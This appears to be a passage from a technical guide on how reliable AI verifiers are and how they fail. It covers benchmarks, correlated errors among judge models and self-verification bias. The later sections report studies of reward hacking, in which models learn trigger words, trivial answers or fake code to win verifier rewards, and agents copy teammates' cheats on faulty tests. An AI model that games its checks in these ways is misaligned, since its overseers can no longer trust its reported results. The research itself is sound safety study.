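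Reusing *T* and *F* for steps from a different model is risky. Fiedler had judges grade answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In maths, the *T* − *F* of one judge, Gemma 4 31B, was 0.64 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, so a single set of error rates would have been reasonable. In biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing by 0.18 magnifies sampling error more than fivefold, and using one model's rates to correct the other's results adds a bias that more verdicts won't remove. In one comparison, correcting with shared rates put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence.

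Fiedler therefore recommends measuring *T* − *F* separately for each model before comparing them. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models shouldn't share error rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since a small audit could easily miss a real difference.

### What public benchmarks measure

A public benchmark can help a developer choose a verifier, but it can't replace an audit. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a maths solution or report that there is none. The 3,400 solutions come from 12 open models and cover problems from school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level maths skills marked the errors, and the team kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, presumably the hardest to judge.

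Let *e* be the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds exactly the right step, and *c* the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The score is the harmonic mean of the two,

2*ec* / (*e* + *c*).

On one set of olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B passed 97.3% of the solutions without errors but found only 19.5% of the errors in the others. The ordinary average of these two rates is 58%, while the harmonic mean, which is zero for a verifier that passes every solution, is 32.5%.

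Verifiers with similar scores can have opposite weaknesses. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 54.6 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 57.8. Qwen2.5-72B missed 61% of the errors but rejected only 7% of the flawless solutions, while QwQ-32B-Preview missed 39% of the errors and rejected 45% of the flawless solutions. A developer choosing a gate should therefore look separately at accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on flawless ones.

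Even these accuracies don't correspond exactly to *T* and *F*. A verifier that notices an error one step late gets no credit, though a gate at that point would still stop the chain. The verifier can also read the whole solution, while a gate has to judge a step before the later ones exist. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when its verifier could read later steps, the share of errors it placed at the wrong step fell from 38% to 16%.

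Three other benchmarks cover different parts of the problem:

- PRMBench gives separate scores for different kinds of fault in a solution. The largest version of GPRM scored 78 for soundness but 67 for simplicity, which covers problems such as redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses open-ended problems from recent olympiads and solutions by frontier models, whose errors are likely to be subtler than those of the older open models in ProcessBench. It marks every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong.
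- AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues' set of web agent runs, tests whether a verifier agrees with experts about a finished run. It doesn't test whether the verifier can find the step that went wrong, and some of its labels may be wrong, as Rosset and colleagues' recheck suggested.

Fan and colleagues found that the best model they tested matched the human label on 81.6% of individual steps taken by tool-using agents. Two human raters agreed on about 89%. The same model found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

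| Task | Highest score in the published comparison | Verifier | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, school maths | 93.2 | o1-mini | December 2024 |
| ProcessBench, hardest olympiad set | 82.4 | o1-mini | December 2024 |
| PRMBench, overall | 74.6 | GPRM, 14 billion parameters | November 2026 |
| First error in runs of tool-using agents | 65.8% | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | March 2026 |
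| First error in failed runs on Agent Error Bench | 54.0% | GPRM, 14 billion parameters | November 2026 |

The o1-mini scores are old but still the highest ProcessBench results in the *GPRM* comparison, which mostly covers models from 2024 and 2025. Current frontier models are much stronger at olympiad maths and would probably do better.

The rows also use different models and measures, so the true gap between maths and agent work could be larger or smaller than they suggest. GPRM was tested on both, which allows a closer comparison. It found the first error in 62–73% of faulty maths solutions, depending on the problem set, and in 54% of failed agent runs. It was trained only on maths, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-4.1, with a simple prompt, found the first error in 28% of the same agent runs.

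Harder maths problems mainly made GPRM reject more flawless solutions. The share it passed fell from 93% on school problems to 78% on olympiad problems, while it found errors at least as often in the olympiad solutions as in the school ones.

### Published error rates

The studies in *Checking the Checkers* show that verifier error rates vary widely. Most of the studies concern final answers, which are usually easier to check than intermediate steps.

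| Verifier and task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, maths answers | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, maths answers | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weaker judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weaker judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they come from the same study and the same problems. The AceMath row comes from tests with artificially corrupted answers, and its 2% might be higher with natural errors. The last two rows compare the judge with a panel of frontier models instead of people, so any error that the panel shared would count as correct.

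Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, because a correct answer can take many forms. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. In general science, where answers vary more in wording, rule-based checkers recognised only 35–58% of correct answers.

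Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because they try only some inputs. In one study, the original tests for a popular set of programming problems passed 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected. But when the researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong. The larger set had errors of its own, so treating its verdicts as correct would have roughly doubled the count of false acceptances.

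*AndroidFlux* also uses a verifier to find the first error in many runs by phone agents. Lim and colleagues had Gemini Flash 3.0 read ten screenshots at a time and propose errors, then recheck each proposal in a separate call. According to human labels, 90.8% of the steps it flagged were real errors, but it found only 50.8% of the errors, so its false acceptance rate was about 49%.

The verifier was right on 95% of steps. These figures imply that about 9% of the steps were errors and that it flagged fewer than 1% of the correct ones. They also imply that about 95% of the steps it accepted were correct, compared with 91% if it had accepted every step. The second call raised the share of flags that were real errors from 87.2% to 90.8%. It barely changed how many errors the system found, since it could only remove proposed flags.

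This balance was sensible for Lim and colleagues because a wrongly flagged step would have started their experiments from the wrong place, while a missed error only gave them fewer cases to use. A gate usually needs to miss fewer errors, even if it wrongly flags more correct steps.

### When to measure again

If the developer changes the verifier's model, prompt or settings, they can test the new version on steps that people have already rated, as long as nobody used those steps to tune it. Small changes are worth testing. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests verifiers of citations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.75, 0.82 and 0.78 as its reasoning budget increased. This test used only 100 citations, so some of that variation may be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score stayed flat as its budget grew, while its cost nearly doubled.

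Changing the model that does the steps requires new ratings, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to recognise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the same verifier, working without reference answers, accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger one's. The error finder in *AndroidFlux* found 70% of the errors made by the weakest agent, Qwen3-VL-2B, but 38% of those made by Mobile-Agent-v3-32B.

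A new mix of tasks can also change the error rates. In the same study of stronger and weaker models, the verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. If a chain starts getting harder documents, the verifier will therefore reject more correct steps. Precision of acceptance will probably fall, since more of the steps will be wrong.

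A developer can tell from the acceptance rate that something has changed, but not what. Suppose the rate rises from 82% to 86% after an update to the extraction model. If *F* is still 30%, accuracy has risen from 80% to about 86%. If the new model's errors are more convincing and *F* has risen to 50%, accuracy is still 80% and more wrong steps are getting through. The developer can only distinguish these cases by having people rate some of the new steps. Rating 20 random steps a week takes little work and provides a steady supply of recent ratings. But if 10% of steps are wrong, collecting 80 wrong ones would take about 40 weeks, so a major update needs a larger audit of its own.

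## Errors that verifier models miss

A verifier's false acceptance rate combines two kinds of mistake. Some are chance errors, where the verifier might well reject the same wrong step if it checked it again. Others are blind spots, where it accepts the wrong step nearly every time. Repeating a check reduces only the chance errors.

Suppose each verifier passes 30% of wrong steps, and a step is accepted only if two verifiers pass it. If their errors are independent, 9% of wrong steps are accepted (0.3 × 0.3). If they share every blind spot and never err by chance, 30% are still accepted. Most pairs of verifiers fall between these two cases. In the table, the "mixed" column assumes that one in five wrong steps falls into a shared blind spot and that each verifier independently passes one in eight of the other wrong steps. The last column assumes that each verifier independently rejects 5% of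 correct steps.

| Verifiers that must all pass the step | Wrong steps passed: independent errors | Wrong steps passed: mixed | Wrong steps passed: all errors shared | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% | 30% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% | 30% | 23% |

In the mixed case, every verifier after the second rejects more correct steps and catches almost no additional errors.

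A developer can estimate which case applies. Running one verifier ten times on steps that people have marked wrong will separate the steps it always passes from those where its verdict changes. For two different verifiers, the developer can compare the share of wrong steps that both pass with the product of their individual rates. If both have the same false acceptance rate *F* and their errors have a correlation of φ, they jointly pass

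*F*² + φ*F*(1 − *F*).

Agreement among several verifier models is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39. With that correlation, two verifiers that each pass 30% of wrong steps would both pass about 17% of them, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. The correct labels came from votes by 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

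### Models checking their own answers

Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain in a study of 37 open models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to school maths and science questions. They compared how well models checked their own solutions, those of other models in their family (such as other sizes of Llama 3) and those of models from other families. Checking other families' solutions gave the largest gains, and self-checking gave the smallest.

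Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Similarly, training the Qwen3 models for reasoning greatly improved their accuracy and made them better at checking other families' work, but they also accepted more of their own errors.

The researchers then measured how similar the models' solutions were by converting each solution into a vector that represents its content and comparing the vectors for the same problem. The more a solver's solutions resembled a verifier's, the more of the solver's wrong answers the verifier accepted. This held both within and between model families.

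Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning models gain little from reviewing their own work. These models already check their work as they solve a problem. Models also seem to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and training for reasoning may strengthen this preference.

It's hard to tell whether a model accepts its own wrong answers because it prefers its own style or because it can't recognise the errors. If it has already fixed the errors it can recognise, most of the remaining ones are errors it can't, so it would accept a large share of its wrong answers even without a preference for its own style. The evidence that models check their own work comes from a search for phrases such as "let me check", which doesn't show whether the checks caught anything. The link with model similarity is also only a correlation, and similar models may lack the same knowledge. On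 either explanation, a verifier from another model family is the better choice.

In the study, checks helped more with logic and maths than with factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking a fact from memory takes about the same knowledge as recalling it.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers, and almost half of all their verdicts were wrong.

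To test whether the models were simply lenient with all errors, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

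Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem, because a model that answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Its verdicts also depended on the image about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. When the researchers swapped the image for a similar one, the model still accepted 66% of the wrong answers it had accepted before and 70% of the right ones.

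A narrower check worked better. When the model's new answer differed from the accepted one, the program turned the difference into a specific question about the image, such as which lung contains a shadow. A fresh call answered this question without seeing either answer, and the result determined whether the accepted answer stood. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. Based on the published counts, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose only from about 43% to 46%. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats, because the two answers then give it no difference to ask about.

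The 71% rate is probably not typical. Jin and colleagues found that models accepted wrong answers far more often for medical images than for general ones, and large models may do better on both. Models' preference for their own errors seems more likely to apply elsewhere, since Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Using another model as the verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong options per question, the figures were 42% and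 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Some of the agreement beyond random choice may come from the questions and not from anything the models have in common, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Either cause makes a verifier miss more errors. Suppose a verifier answers each question itself, passes the solver's answer if the two match, and gets half of the questions wrong that the solver gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the verifier passes 30% of the solver's wrong answers. If they chose among the wrong options at random, it would pass 17%.

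A verifier like this also rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A developer who upgrades the model being checked but keeps the old verifier may therefore see little increase in the share of that model's answers that are accepted.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap in errors. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

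*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure of how similar two models' answers are, corrected for chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, they would agree 52% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3). If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not just their final choices.

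Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, answering 51% correctly against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. They warn that developers may come to rely on model verifiers most when the verifiers and the models they check make the most similar mistakes.

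These correlations are among models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Results from newer models on longer tasks are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking research reports and code against written criteria, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the code. The models tended to make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. But a low overlap can still be above chance. If two verifiers each got 10% of their verdicts wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong.

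### A second reviewer from another model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second review is more useful if it comes from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. One review by Opus 4.6 in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%), significantly fewer.

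However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 (p = 0.18). The first comparison may therefore reflect GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than the benefit of combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored no higher than the same-model reviews.

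The two reviewers found partly different errors, but they also missed some of the same ones. Song's counts imply that if the reviews had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65.

The same-model records are also unreliable. They contain only findings that another session had copied into files, not the reviewer's original output. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the run that found 56. The program that scored the findings compared them with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 reviews in that run were in English, so it may have missed some correct findings. Across other combinations of runs, mixed pairs also found more of the errors (45–57%) than same-model pairs (30–43%), but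 this doesn't resolve these problems.

These studies support using a second verifier that is at least as capable as the first and comes from a different model family. If the choice is between a weak model from another family and a strong one from the same family, the number of the first verifier's misses that each one catches on labelled steps matters more than its family.

### Plausible wrong values

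A wrong number or fact is hard to notice if it looks normal. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge 300 clinical texts and no source to compare them with. About half of the texts contained one error that doctors had labelled. At a cut-off that falsely flagged 10% of the correct texts, the judge caught 51% of the errors.

Comparing the value with its source catches many of these errors, but the comparison has to cover what the value refers to. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a gate for data that a model extracted from physics papers. Of 816 values, the gate stopped 86 because the physics papers were quoting them from other work. A verifier that only looked for the number on the page would have passed these. It would also pass last year's debt in the filing pipeline, so the check there must include the year.

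Rules that connect several values can catch errors without consulting a source. In the physics data, a single rule about crystal symmetry stopped 20 values. But a rule catches only errors that break it. If the extraction step took every balance sheet figure from last year's column, assets would still equal liabilities plus equity, so a rule checking that equation would miss the error.

### Omissions

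An omitted fact leaves no sentence for a verifier to check. Fox and colleagues tested this with notes that summarise medical consultations. They removed, added or altered one fact in a complete note, then gave a judge model the note and the transcript. Eight versions of the judge rated the flawed note below the intact one 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact had been removed, compared with 50% for guessing.

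The judge did even worse when it saw one note at a time, as it would in practice. The version that did best in pairwise comparisons flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions, but also 6.5% of complete notes. Repeated votes, different scoring formats and new wording didn't make the judge useful, as expected if it consistently misses omissions.

Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking whether each one appeared in the note, helped detect omissions. Checking each fact separately caught 24.6% of the omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that carried out the same procedure caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Neither method worked when a fact missing from one section of the note still appeared under another heading.

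Other studies also find omissions hard to detect. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that researchers had altered. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries that had been added, but only 10–15% of the correct entries that had been removed. In Song's experiment, the reviewers found 35–58% of the factual errors, but only 14–21% of the missing functions.

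Better prompt wording can help models catch some omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models noticed missing steps in written reasoning. With a general prompt, they found 31% of the missing steps. With a prompt that described the kinds of error to look for, they found 79%, with the same rate of false alarms. Wording may help here because a missing step leaves a visible gap in an argument, whereas a note can read well without one of its facts.

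The most reliable approach is to check the output against a list of required contents that someone has written from the sources before seeing the output. For the credit report, this list might include any change of auditor and any pending lawsuit. The check will still miss anything in the filing that the list's writer overlooked.

### A false premise shared with the author

If a verifier accepts the same false assumption as the model it checks, every later step may look correct. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade university-level proofs that human experts had also graded. When the statement to be proved was false, the experts scored the supposed proofs 0, but nearly every model scored them between 0.9 and 1.

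Even a proof checker will pass a valid proof of the wrong statement if someone mistranslated the original question. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) therefore tests formal statements with actual numbers, which exposed many faulty translations that a model had missed when it compared the wording. In one dataset, 8 of the 12 flagged statements had real defects, though they had been labelled correct.

The best check on a factual premise is an independent record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise citations of internet standards that newer ones had replaced. When given the relevant line from a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. GPT-5.5 also stopped raising false alarms about standards still in force, which it had raised in 8 of 48 cases without the record. But the judges mostly repeated what was in the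 record, so they are likely to miss errors wherever it has gaps.

No dependable check exists for assumptions that no record or calculation can test. A developer can use a separate model call to list the assumptions before showing the model the finished work, but a model that makes the same false assumption may not identify it as an assumption.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier may pass faulty reasoning because the final answer is right. In one example, a model calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, 2π*r*, and gets 4π, which happens to be correct. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that 17% of the answers it collected to university-level science and engineering problems were right despite flawed reasoning. Eight verifiers caught between 4.7% and 45.9% of the examples of this kind in the paper's benchmark.

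The researchers kept only solutions on which one of these verifiers, gpt-oss-120b, gave conflicting verdicts across eight attempts. Its detection rate of 45.9% is therefore partly due to this selection, and all eight verifiers might do better on ordinary examples. The researchers don't report results on this subset for the strongest models, which did much better on the benchmark as a whole.

Checking each step separately catches many of these errors. Wang (2026), in *DATUM*, planted errors in 283 pieces of reasoning about maps and places without changing their correct conclusions. A judge that read the whole text located 18% of the errors, but it located 81% when it had to label every statement. A checker with fixed geographical rules located 90%. The Qwen team also found that verifiers trained on step labels do better on these errors than those trained on continuation labels.

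### Evidence far back in a long record

An agent may read a page early in its run and contradict it a hundred actions later. The verifier then has the evidence but may not connect it with the agent's claim. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that most failed agent runs had such evidence in their records before the failure, and that the agents usually ignored it.

That study didn't measure how detection changes as the evidence moves further back, so it is less clear how much distance matters. The closest experiments varied how much the verifier read at once. In Wang's map experiment, the judge missed most errors in a short text until it had to consider each statement separately. On Fang and colleagues' number triangles, the same model did far better when it saw one addition at a time.

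The most promising check is to search the record for evidence on each claim and show the verifier only the relevant parts, as the Universal Verifier does with screenshots. The search can also miss key evidence. A developer can test for this by inserting the same contradiction near the start, middle and end of a record and comparing how often the verifier finds it.

### Fluent or confident wording

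Persuasive writing can lead a verifier model to miss weak reasoning. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%. Even if the model passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of those they failed. The researchers suggest that some judges reward persuasive language, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of difficult mathematics. To do that, they would have needed to test plainer and more confident versions of the same faulty proof.

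*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in analyses of software vulnerabilities. Researchers removed or reordered steps in the analyses, and the fluent surrounding text made the gaps hard for a model judge to notice. GPT-4.1 caught 10% to 75% of the faults, depending on their type, and wrongly flagged up to 16% of sound analyses. A Mistral model caught nearly all faults of most types, but only by flagging up to 26% of the sound analyses. Programs that compared the analysis with a structured list of the expected steps found the gaps with almost no false alarms.

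Developers can reduce the influence of style on a verifier by converting the text into short, plain claims and removing the author's explanations and statements of confidence. The conversion needs its own check, because a model that rewrites a vague argument may fill in the missing steps. The check matters more if the author is a model in training, because it can learn whatever wording its verifier rewards.

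## What happens when a model is trained or selected against its verifier

An audit measures how often a verifier accepts the wrong steps that a model ordinarily makes. If the developer then rewards the model for passing the verifier, the model's wrong steps shift toward the kinds the verifier accepts, so the false acceptance rate rises even though the verifier hasn't changed. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates has a similar effect without any training, as does repeatedly editing a prompt and keeping the changes that raise the pass rate.

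### Choosing from many candidates

Suppose a model gets a certain step right in 70% of attempts. Another 29% of attempts contain ordinary errors, which the verifier scores low and rejects. The last 1% contain an error that the verifier fails to detect, and it scores these attempts higher than correct ones. An audit would put the verifier's false acceptance rate at about 3%, since it accepts one wrong attempt in 30.

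If the chain makes *n* attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is correct only if at least one attempt is correct and none falls into the blind spot. The chance of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.29ⁿ. The last column shows what happens if the chain instead picks at random among the attempts the verifier accepts.

| Attempts | Correct if the chain keeps the highest score | Correct if it picks any accepted attempt |
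|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 95% | 98% |
| 16 | 85% | 99% |
| 64 | 53% | 99% |
| 256 | 8% | 99% |

More attempts raise the chance that the top-scoring one is wrong in a way the verifier misses. Picking at random from the accepted attempts avoids this, and accuracy levels off at the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives formulas for both rules and shows that either can be better in practice. On maths problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random pick among answers that model judges had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the figures were about 43% and 46–49%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that quality first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, as in the example. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites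 a proof that choosing the top score runs into this problem when the number of candidates is large.

Human ratings also show accepted answers getting worse as attempts increase. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had Qwen3-8B attempt maths problems up to eight times while a program checked the final answers. Three mathematicians then judged 100 accepted answers from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from. They rejected 28% of the answers to problems where one of the first two attempts had passed, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came later. Many of the rejected answers were probably right but had faulty reasoning, which the program didn't check. The problems that needed more attempts were also harder, so the increase is partly the effect of retries described earlier. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B,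 rejected only 7%, 10% and 13% of answers from the same groups, so a developer who relied on it would have missed most of the answers the mathematicians rejected.

### Training on a verifier's scores

In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If the verifier passes a wrong answer, training reinforces it as much as a correct one.

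Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted flaws in an accurate arithmetic checker and used the flawed versions to train small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One flawed checker also accepted answers that were roughly right. By about step 50 of 500, it accepted nearly every wrong answer, which left the models little to learn from. Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to working that was mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model reached 86% when trained with an accurate checker.

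The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted near-correct answers only if they fell on one side of the true value. At the start, it accepted fewer wrong answers than the version that allowed them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to err on the accepted side.

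### Process reward models and wording

Process reward models, which learn from labelled steps, have the same weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on hard competition problems, using the score from a process reward model called Skywork as the only reward. That score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the model never solved more than about 4% of the problems. When the researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the reward it had gained in training disappeared, a result Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey.

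To find out what the model had learned, the researchers took its solutions to new problems and reworded them without changing the maths.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 43% of that gain (0.169). Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so the 0.169 drop probably came from phrasing that the small model had picked up in training. The other 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since the model still solved almost no problems.

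When trained against a different process reward model, which looks for the first wrong step, the small model learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so it got a perfect score. These are extreme cases, because a model this weak could rarely earn a reward by solving the problems.

Models can also exploit how a verifier divides work into steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), some models trained only on step scores learned to give trivial answers, and one put its whole solution into a single long step. Having the surrounding program decide where each step ends is therefore safer. Gupta and Joshi report that some prompted judges accept answers with no content.

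### When a noisy verifier still trains a better model

Other studies have found that a model can learn well from a verifier that is often wrong. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that if the verifier's errors are random, the effect of training depends on *T* − *F*, where *T* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and *F* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *T* − *F* is positive, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, but learns more slowly. If it is negative, training makes the model worse.

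Gupta and Joshi's experiments on programming tasks showed an effect in the same direction, but real training has to stop at some point. They report that at a difference of 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the verdicts on a whole group of answers to the same problem. Reversing 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, reversing 30% lowered it by about two, and reversing 40% lowered it much more. These estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at 20% could be as much as 2.9 points. A reversed group trains the model in exactly the wrong direction, so with 20% reversed, the average update still points in the right direction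 but has 60% of its strength (1 − 2 × 0.2). Reversing the verdicts on just 10% of individual answers lowered the best score by about four points, more than reversing 30% of groups did.

The errors in both studies were random and changed each time, so the model had no pattern to exploit. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with model judges, the choice of judge mattered a lot. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. By comparison, it scored 0.900 with real tests and 0.487 before training. Training with the 4-billion-parameter judge helped at first, but the model's score later fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Each judge was used in only one training run.

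Some consistent errors are fairly harmless too. Consistent false rejections mostly delay learning. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. False acceptances may also do little damage if the model can't learn to trigger them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete software tests raised the training score by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

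Wrong reference answers do more harm than random errors. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that earlier claims of successful training on entirely wrong answers relied on data that still contained correct ones. After they removed the correct answers, the trained model was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on clean data. In a task that turns questions into database queries, real human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

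Together, these results suggest that a developer can tolerate a fair amount of random error and many false rejections. The most dangerous errors are wrong answers that the verifier accepts every time and that the model can easily learn to produce.

### Accepted cheats as examples for other agents

An accepted error can spread even if no model is trained on it, because later agents can read it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. A program labelled each entry accepted if the code passed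 the visible tests and rejected otherwise.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The first cheats in these teams arose naturally, so some of this gap could be due to problems that were easier to cheat on. But in a controlled version, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The 44% is probably high because the agents had been told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, adding only that sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

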